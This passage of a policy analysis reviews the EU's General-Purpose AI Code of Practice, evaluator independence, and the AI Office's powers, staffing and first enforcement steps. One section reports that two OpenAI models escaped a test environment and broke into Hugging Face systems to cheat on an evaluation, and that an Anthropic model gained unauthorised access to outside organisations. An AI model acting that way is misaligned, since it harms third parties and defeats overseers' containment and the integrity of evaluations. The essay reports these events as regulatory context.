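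This is a step towards the accreditation scheme in the statement's second recommendation, but a score is not yet official approval. Evaluators have also been writing their own rules. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, Anderljung among them, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, AI companies may not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on the findings. The letter also asks for funding that would continue even if the findings were unflattering.

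The letter cites the forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example of such terms. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the standard for overlooking evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting work and pending job offers. He adds that the standard cannot stop companies from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

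The AI Office plans to return to these questions in January 2027 at a workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 asks who should grade such evaluators, what they should be free to publish, and whether they need cooling-off periods and regular rotation to stay independent.

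## How did interface judge the final code, and how has that judgement held up?

interface published its assessment of the finished code on 17 July 2025, and one of the two authors, Ema Prović, worked for the AI Office. In a disclosure at the end of *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović explain that the European Commission has the right to review its staff's publications for accuracy and sensitive information. They add that the views are their own and not the Commission's.

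The brief is therefore well informed but not fully independent, since Prović was in effect assessing an employer's work. It is unknown whether the Commission reviewed the brief or asked for changes. The brief does criticise the code, but the AI Office would welcome one of its main warnings, that the office needs more experts. The doubts it raises about the compute threshold count for more because they are less convenient for the Commission. Nothing suggests that Soder was already planning her own later move to the AI Office.

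### Legal force for existing principles

Soder and Prović see little new in the code's principles. The G7's Hiroshima Process, the promises AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and British and American guidance already called for risk management, model evaluations, cybersecurity and outside scrutiny. The copyright chapter is the exception, because it follows existing EU law. They conclude that the code serves mainly to "formalise and add legal weight to emerging international norms".

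They find the European approach distinctive in how it pursues these aims. It is more prescriptive, with templates, deadlines and rules on what companies must test and when. It is also backed by law, with the threat of fines, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute cannot enforce anything. Strictly speaking, only the AI Act is enforceable, which they acknowledge by calling the code's procedures "quasi-binding".

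The last difference is broad participation in the drafting. Traditional standards bodies offer less access and may charge for it. Soder and Prović cite polls showing that the public distrusts rules made by companies or governments alone, including one in which 82% of American voters said that technology executives cannot regulate themselves. These polls show demand for wider participation, but they don't show that participants had much influence on this text. Soder and Prović mention the risk of token participation but not the separate workshops for model providers.

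### What the code asks of systemic-risk providers

The brief summarises the duties for systemic-risk models accurately but briefly. The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, adds details that show how prescriptive it is:

- The provider completes its Safety and Security Framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and reviews it at least once a year.
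- It normally defines risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also estimates when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far.
- Its safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. It must also protect the model against theft, including by its own staff.
- Its Model Report explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The full report may follow up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and has an interim report.
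- It reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within fifteen.
- It divides responsibility for risk within the company. In the arrangement that the code presumes to be sufficient, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Small companies have simpler rules.

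Soder and Prović hope these documents will become the first detailed record of how leading AI companies manage risk, which regulators elsewhere could learn from. But much of that record will stay with the AI Office, because EU confidentiality rules cover what signatories send it, and signatories publish summaries only where necessary.

### Mitigations, whistleblowers and a missing subject

It is too strong to say, as interface does, that the code demands state-of-the-art safety mitigations without describing which ones. The code gives eight kinds of mitigation as examples, such as removing harmful material from training data, filtering a model's answers, training it to refuse certain requests and releasing it first to vetted users. But none is compulsory, so a provider still decides what is appropriate. The security rules are firmer, because a signatory that departs from the listed measures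 must achieve the same objectives in another way.

Their criticism about whistleblowers is more serious. Earlier drafts contained protections for them, but according to Soder and Prović the final text "only references" the EU's whistleblower directive, which probably would not protect staff in the United States. The code does also mention telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. But it lists both only as examples of a "healthy risk culture", so Soder and Prović are right that the protection is weak.

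The chairs of the safety chapter shared this concern and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, which it has since done. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool through which people who work with model providers can report violations. The tool makes reporting safer but does not extend the directive to employees outside the EU.

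The brief barely mentions external evaluation, the subject of interface's March statement. Four months after Soder called for mandatory outside assessment, she and Prović write only that providers must conduct external evaluations "under specific circumstances". This phrase understates the final rule, which makes outside evaluation the default. They do not discuss whether the rule is strict enough or who counts as independent, and they omit a related duty to give outside evaluators free access to many models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

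This may be because the brief is partly an explainer, because Soder was satisfied with the compromise, or because an AI Office official could not comment on a disputed rule that the office would have to apply. Whatever the reason, the brief cannot be taken as interface's judgement of the measure it had campaigned for.

### Do 33 models mean too many providers?

Soder and Prović's most specific criticism is about the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. They write that the drafters meant the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers, but that the threshold would already capture about 33 models, a figure they take from the research group Epoch AI. They call this a "notable discrepancy".

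One figure counts providers and the other counts models. Thirty-three models would be about two each for 15 providers, or six or seven each for 5. Either is plausible for companies that release several models a year, so 33 models could be consistent with the drafters' intention. Some of the 33 may not have been on the EU market, and a provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. The relevant figure is the number of providers with a model above the threshold on the EU market, which the paper does not give.

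The chairs made a better argument for the same conclusion. In their view, the threshold worked when the Act passed because only a handful of models exceeded it, but estimates suggested that hundreds would within a few years. A model can then exceed the threshold and still be far less capable than the best models. The chairs proposed raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, making it quicker to contest the presumption, or announcing that enforcement would focus on risks specific to the most advanced models.

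The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold by December 2026. It had also not revised the code by September 2026, when the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still presented the text of 10 July 2025. Soder and Prović had warned that the code would become obsolete without regular updates. The AI Office has promised to review it every two years, which meets their request for a predictable schedule, but the first review is not due until 2027. In the meantime, the code's requirements can become stricter without a new text because they refer to the "state of the art".

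### Who signed

The brief reports that OpenAI and Mistral had "already signed the Code". This was at best premature, because the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on the same day as the brief. Both companies were among the 26 signatories on the first official list two weeks later, along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Euronews, 2025).

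Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). TechInformed noted that the list of signatories included no Chinese companies.

The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September. Eight little-known organisations were no longer listed and one new name had been added, but every large provider on the April list remained. Meta and the Chinese developers were still absent. Soder and Prović had expected the code to become the practical route for most providers, and this has proved right for the leading American and European companies, except Meta and, in part, xAI.

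They also expected providers outside the code to face more scrutiny. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission promises this in its guidelines. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies under the most visible pressure at the end of 2026, have both signed the code.

### Powers and staff

The brief's main forecast was that the code would succeed only if the AI Office had the expertise and political backing to enforce the Act. The office gained its powers on 2 August 2026, as planned. Christoph describes three, which become progressively more intrusive:

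1. The office can demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can do this if the information it has is insufficient or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk (Article 92).
3. It can require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).

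Before using the second or third power, the office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

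Soder and Prović wanted the office to hire from technology companies and leading research institutions, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done. The chairs called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also wanted higher pay, faster hiring and a team to follow the latest developments in AI.

Just before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit using them had 36 staff. The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the office clearly had far fewer staff than the chairs thought necessary. Recent amendments to the Act have added to its work by making it responsible for AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least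 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The office has found some help outside its own staff. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it has the scientific panel and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In November 2026 it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum, so someone is doing at least part of the monitoring that the chairs found missing. Soder and Prović's warning about capacity has still held up well, because a small team can send questions but would find it much harder to evaluate several companies' models at once.

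### Political will

Soder and Prović feared that the Commission would give in to pressure from the American government, though they were encouraged by reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had ruled out trading away the EU's digital rules. In August 2025 the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

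The EU then softened other parts of the Act. Member states gave the amendments final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Some duties for "high-risk" systems, such as assessing their effect on fundamental rights, were delayed until December 2027, but the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

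The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, contrasts these requests with the "very cooperative" supervision of the year before. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the companies. The Commission also asked more than 30 firms how they comply with copyright rules.

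By then the AI Office had a specific reason to ask about security. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

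According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

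So far, the Commission has shown more resolve than was feared in the brief, but it has mainly used the mildest of its powers. The incidents were so prominent that doing nothing would have been difficult, so they are a poor test of whether it would act in a less obvious case. The outcome is also uncertain because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The pace is similar to that of enforcement under the Digital Services Act. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first cases under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

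### Two harsher verdicts

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, rejected the code the day after the brief appeared. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes his complaint that it creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and goes far beyond the Act. Soder and Prović, by contrast, expected the code to give providers legal certainty.

Kaplan has a point on both counts. The rule on outside evaluators, for example, goes further than the Act's express wording. The code also left questions of interpretation open. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analysed how to read the code's rules on responsibility within companies and gave a detailed checklist for one of them. But refusing to sign does not remove the uncertainty, because Meta must still meet the same broad duties in the Act, without an agreed way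 of showing that it has.

Some civil society groups worried instead that the rules depend too much on trust. In November 2026 The Future Society, where the co-author of interface's March statement had worked, wrote to EU leaders with Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the Commission to enforce the Act and the code in full, with model evaluations, fines and withdrawals from the market if necessary. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves, and called on the EU to develop the means to check those claims.

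This criticism is more fundamental than those in the brief. Soder and Prović ask whether the AI Office will have enough experts to examine the companies' reports, whereas the groups question in their letter whether the reports are reliable. Their examples include evaluation results and the amount of computation used in training. A provider that understated its computation could appear to be below the threshold and avoid the stricter rules.
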